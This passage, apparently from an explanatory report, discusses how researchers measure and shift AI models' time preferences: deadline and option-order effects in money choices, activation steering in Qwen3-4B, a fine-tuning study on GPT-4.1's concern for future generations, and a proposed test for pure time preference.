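Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models took account of deadlines. Each model answered 960 prompts that offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts set a time horizon for the decision. When the horizon was one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the $20,000 in all or nearly all of these cases. Most of the small open models chose it less than half the time. The researchers think the Claude models may simply follow a rule of choosing the short-term option for anything under ten years. That rule gives the right answers here, but a model can follow it without working out which payment can arrive.

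Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, was right about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. Yet its internal activations differed clearly between time horizons, which ranged from seconds to centuries.

The order of the options also mattered when the prompt gave no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first, so its overall rate of 55% does not indicate a balanced attitude to the future. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose it about 90% of the time, and the order affected them much less. Rewording the scenario, for instance as a committee's decision instead of a personal one, changed some models' share of long-term choices by more than 20 percentage points.

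Even consistently choosing the ten-year payment shows only modest patience. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over the extra nine and a half years requires an annual return of about 18%, so anyone who discounts money at a lower rate should wait. GPT-5.4 waited in only 62.5% of the prompts that offered $100,000, but always waited for $300,000 or more.

### Changing the preference from inside

If a model's time preference is unstable, developers might want to set it directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish short-term answers from long-term ones using the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. At layer 26, the classifier was right 99.2% of the time.

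The researchers then found the direction in which the two groups of activations differ and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was running. At layer 22, this raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. It also shifted the model's free-form advice from dealing with urgent problems to planning strategically. Subtracting the direction made short-term answers more likely. Slightly stronger interventions reduced the quality of the text.

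This method is promising, but it doesn't set a discount factor. It makes long-term answers more likely without determining how much a benefit in a given year counts, so a developer couldn't use it to give the model a δ of 0.5%. The researchers call their evidence suggestive, and they tested only one small model. The best layer for detecting the preference wasn't the best one for changing it, so a developer who can read a preference from a model's activations may not be able to change it there.

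### Why choices about money don't reveal δ

A model that answers every question as if it discounted money at 5% a year could still give full weight to later people. If a savings account pays 5%, a user who takes $100 today will have $105 in a year, so a good adviser should recommend against giving up the $100 for less than $105 in a year, whatever the adviser's own attitude to the future. Inflation and the risk that a payment never arrives are also reasons to prefer money now.

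The rates in *EconEvals* are closest to a consumption discount rate for one living user, because the person who waits for the money is also the person who gets it. Using them as rates of pure time preference would be a serious mistake. A planner who applied GPT-5's rate of 4.9% a year to welfare would give people a century from now less than 1% of the weight of people today, and GPT-5's answers about $100 do not show that it would favour such a policy.

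### Views about future generations

*Story Imprinting* comes closer by testing moral views. Its researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character argues either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. Small details, such as a sweatshirt or a cup, connect that character with an elite university or a less prestigious one. The researchers then asked the model 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 questions in which it had to choose between two fictional charities.

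| Training | Future-focused open answers | Future-focused charity choices |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Elite characters favour future generations | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| University assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour people alive today | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Before this training, GPT-4.1 mostly favoured people alive today. That preference was easy to change, but the two measures gave different results for what changed it. Stories that gave neither side the more prestigious universities hardly affected the open answers, but they raised the share of future-focused charity choices from 16% to 69%. A single percentage from either test therefore describes the model's values poorly. The same training method also made the model more or less concerned with future generations depending only on which universities the stories mentioned.

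The test doesn't isolate pure time preference either. In the stories, the arguments for helping people now include the claims that poverty and disease are easier to address and that long-term forecasts are unreliable. Someone with no pure time preference (δ = 0) could accept both claims and give to the charity that helps people now. Someone who discounts later welfare by 1% a year might still support the other charity because it could prevent a catastrophe that would affect billions of people.

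### A test that would isolate δ

A better experiment would compare equal harms to different people at different dates and keep everything else the same. For example, researchers could ask a model to choose between two programmes that prevent the same painful illness. One would spare 100 people in 2030, and the other would spare N people in 2130, none of whom is alive today. The question would state that both groups are certain to exist, that they are equally rich and otherwise equally healthy, and that both programmes are certain to work. If the model switches to the later programme at some number N, its pure time preference is

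δ = (N/100)^(1/100) − 1.

Switching at N = 100 means δ is zero. Switching at 165 means δ is 0.5% a year, at 270 it is 1%, and at 724 it is 2%.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why a single question with N = 100 wouldn't be enough. An impartial model has no reason to prefer either programme at N = 100, so it might choose each one half the time. A model that always picks the first option would also choose each programme half the time once the researchers had swapped the order. Researchers could tell the two models apart by also asking at N = 95 and N = 105, because the impartial model would choose the earlier programme in one case and the later programme in the other, whichever option came first.

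Certainty is harder to control, because a model may doubt that anyone can guarantee what will happen in 2130. Researchers could ask it how likely the later group is to exist. If it answers 90%, a switch at N = 111 is consistent with complete impartiality, since 90% of 111 is about 100. They could also repeat the question with patients who are separated by distance instead of time. If the model also favours nearby patients, its answers about 2130 may reflect a general preference for people who are close in space or time.

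A model's stated view may also differ from how it plans. The reservoir problem is a simple check, because the best plan changes at a δ of about 0.3% a year. If a model's stated view is that all generations should be treated equally but its plan drains the reservoir, either its planning is poor or the stated view doesn't describe its behaviour.

### What the laboratories ask for

Developers could also decide how their models should treat later people and train them accordingly. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has listed five values since October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these headings concerns time or later generations. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. On that basis, a model would normally take its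 time preference from whoever gives the instructions. If a water authority discounts welfare at 3% a year, the model would normally use that rate in its advice.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the models to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. This helps guard against flattery that feels good now but does harm later. The guidance covers only that user's future, though, so a model could follow it perfectly while giving no weight to people born after the user dies.
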